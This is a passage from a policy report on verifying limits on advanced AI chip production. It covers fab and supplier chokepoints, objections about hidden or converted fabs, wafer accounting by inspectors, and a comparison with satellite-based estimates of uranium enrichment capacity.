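Supporters of these proposals argue that fabs are much easier to track than the places where chips end up. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres worldwide. A state could also split its chips between small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and is hard to distinguish from other users of electricity.

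Fabs also depend on very few suppliers. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used in leading AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to this memory. A state that wanted a secret supply of the best chips would have to replace or deceive several of these companies. It would also need some of the few people with the right skills. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a few hundred to a few thousand people have the expertise for frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication. They conclude that other states could probably prevent covert production for years.

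Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of how large and complex it would have to be. They also argue that if monitoring failed, states could still halt production altogether because there are so few plants to close.

Harack and colleagues also argue that a country has limited money and a limited pool of engineers, so the more it puts into declared fabs, the less it has left for secret ones. Other states could use this to estimate roughly how much production a country might be hiding.

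The cases in Arizona, Wuhan and Shenzhen support the claim that large fabs are hard to hide. But those fabs were all built openly, so the cases don't show how well a search would find a fab its owner was trying to hide.

### Objections

The short list of fabs depends partly on the assumption that advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet machines. Wasil and colleagues point out that an inspector who found one would know what kinds of chip the fab could make. But not finding one wouldn't rule out advanced chips, because SMIC makes 7 nm chips with older deep ultraviolet machines. Inspectors would therefore have to check many fabs that officially make only older chips. They could probably rule out most of the more than 1,600 fabs in SEMI's database quickly, but might well have more than 20 left to watch.

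The argument about suppliers is also weaker for China than for the rest of the world. SiCarrier and other Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace foreign equipment, and one Shenzhen fab reportedly uses only Chinese tools, so watching ASML's sales would reveal nothing about such a fab. The Chinese suppliers would have to open their records, which would require their government's consent.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips, a smaller or simpler fab could be enough to break an agreement, and building one in secret would become feasible. They argue, however, that even a small fab would be easier to find than the data centre using its chips. That is plausible for a new building, but much less convincing for an existing fab that switches from 28 nm to 7 nm chips, because the conversion happens indoors and images don't show the process node.

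Another long-term worry for Scher and Thiergart is that highly capable AI systems might help a state find a different way of making chips. The current list of suppliers would then be a poor guide to what needs watching.

Even at a known fab, outside estimates are too imprecise to enforce a cap. With all the evidence, the estimate for the invented fab ranged from 3,100 to 9,300 advanced wafers a month. If a treaty limited that fab to the central estimate of 5,400, its owner could exceed the limit by two-thirds and still look compliant. The draft treaty sets a limit of 16 chips. No estimate of a fab's output could reveal a diversion that small, so states would have to track the chips themselves.

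Harack and colleagues note that, more generally, it is easier to prove that something exists than to prove that it doesn't. A government can invite inspectors into every fab it has declared, but their visits can't prove that it has no others. Satellite images are more useful than inspectors for finding undeclared fabs, because inspectors need to know where to go.

### What inspectors would have to count

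Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes three possible sources of undeclared chips and proposes checks for each. The last column of the table adds what satellite images could contribute.

| Source of undeclared chips | Proposed checks | Contribution of satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Declared machines in a declared fab | Monitor purchases of materials and everything that leaves the site | None |
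| Undeclared machines in a declared fab | Inspect the fab, check the building's design for hidden rooms, and monitor purchases of tools | Slight, such as an unexplained extension |
| An undeclared fab | Monitor suppliers' sales of tools and materials | They may reveal the building |

Blank wafers would probably be the best material to monitor. CXMT's purchases of them were an imperfect guide to its wafer starts, probably because it was using up its stock, but an inspector with access to the storeroom could correct for this:

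wafers started = stock at the beginning + wafers bought − stock at the end

Suppose a fab starts a quarter with 40,000 blank wafers, buys 60,000 more and ends with 10,000. It has used 90,000, or 30,000 a month, although its purchases alone would suggest 20,000 a month. The inspector would still have to find out what happened to those wafers, because research, scrap and unsold stock can leave a gap between wafers started and wafers sold, as they may have at SMIC.

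Counting wafers doesn't show which node they were for. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum production from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. The machines in the earlier example could handle up to 15,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, but the fab might use them mostly for older chips. To check a cap of 5,000 7 nm wafers a month, inspectors would need the production records for each machine.

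Inspectors could also examine the wafers. Wasil and colleagues propose taking samples partway through production to check whether chips have the security features an agreement requires. Like a teardown, the samples could reveal the process node, but they would also show which fab made the chip. However, Harack and colleagues note that checking the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys it, so inspectors could test only a small share of chips this way.

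This would be far more access than chipmakers now allow. CXMT, for example, withheld its wafer capacity even from investors. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only the access they need to detect a violation. To verify a cap on advanced wafers, inspectors would still need some of a fab's most closely guarded information, such as how it uses its lithography machines.

### The comparison with uranium enrichment

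The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note. Outside analysts also use images of enrichment plants, which raise the share of the uranium isotope that reactors need. These analysts measure a plant's capacity to separate isotopes in separative work units (SWU) a year.

In *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023*, Hui Zhang used satellite images, local government documents and other Chinese sources to follow two plants that each took about eight years to build.

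| Stage | Third plant at Emeishan | Fifth plant at Lanzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Construction visible | February 2015 | Late 2014 |
| Construction suspended | By February 2016 | Late 2015 |
| Construction resumed | 2019 | Second half of 2022 |
| Main construction finished | About November 2021 | Early 2023 |
| First operation | January 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
| Estimated capacity | 1.5–2 million SWU a year | 1.5–2 million SWU a year |

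Most of the construction dates came from the images, but the date the plant began operating came from Chinese sources. For fabs, that date usually comes from company statements. Work at Lanzhou stopped for nearly seven years, and the plant began operating within about a year and a half after it resumed. A state monitoring chip production would therefore need to keep checking abandoned fab shells, because an owner could equip one long after outsiders had lost interest.

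The capacity estimates for enrichment plants are much narrower than those for fabs. The top of Zhang's range is only a third higher than the bottom. For a building the size of one of Micron's New York fabs, the top of the range estimated from roof area alone was five times the bottom. Zhang's range is narrower partly because Zhang also had information about the machines inside.

Enrichment is easier to estimate because a plant repeats the same machine many times. A gas centrifuge separates only a little uranium, so a plant links thousands of them together. In a hall filled with one model:

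capacity = floor area × centrifuges per square metre × SWU per centrifuge per year

Two halls with the same machines and layout should have about the same capacity per square metre, so an analyst who knows the capacity of one can estimate the other's. Identical fab buildings can differ in capacity, because a fab's capacity depends on its scarcest tool and on the process node.

The method still depends on knowing the centrifuge model, which can't be identified from the roof. Zhang believes that both new plants use second-generation machines, while the two older plants at Emeishan use the first generation. If that is wrong, both capacity estimates are probably wrong too. The article also doesn't give the floor areas or the capacity of each machine, so a reader can't repeat the calculation.

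Analysts can check an estimate of a country's uranium enrichment capacity against its reactors' demand for fuel. Zhang puts China's capacity at about 11 million separative work units (SWU) a year and assumes that each gigawatt of reactors needs about 130,000 SWU a year. The 70 gigawatts that China planned to have by 2025 would need 9.1 million, so the estimate is plausible for a country that mainly supplies itself and is still building reactors. Analysts have no comparable check for advanced chips, because the number that AI companies would buy has no fixed relation to anything an outsider can count.

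Enrichment plants, like fabs, can change what they produce without looking any different from outside. The same capacity can produce a large amount of reactor fuel or a much smaller amount of highly enriched uranium for weapons. Nuclear inspectors therefore take measurements inside the plant, and inspectors checking a limit on advanced chips would have to do the same inside fabs.
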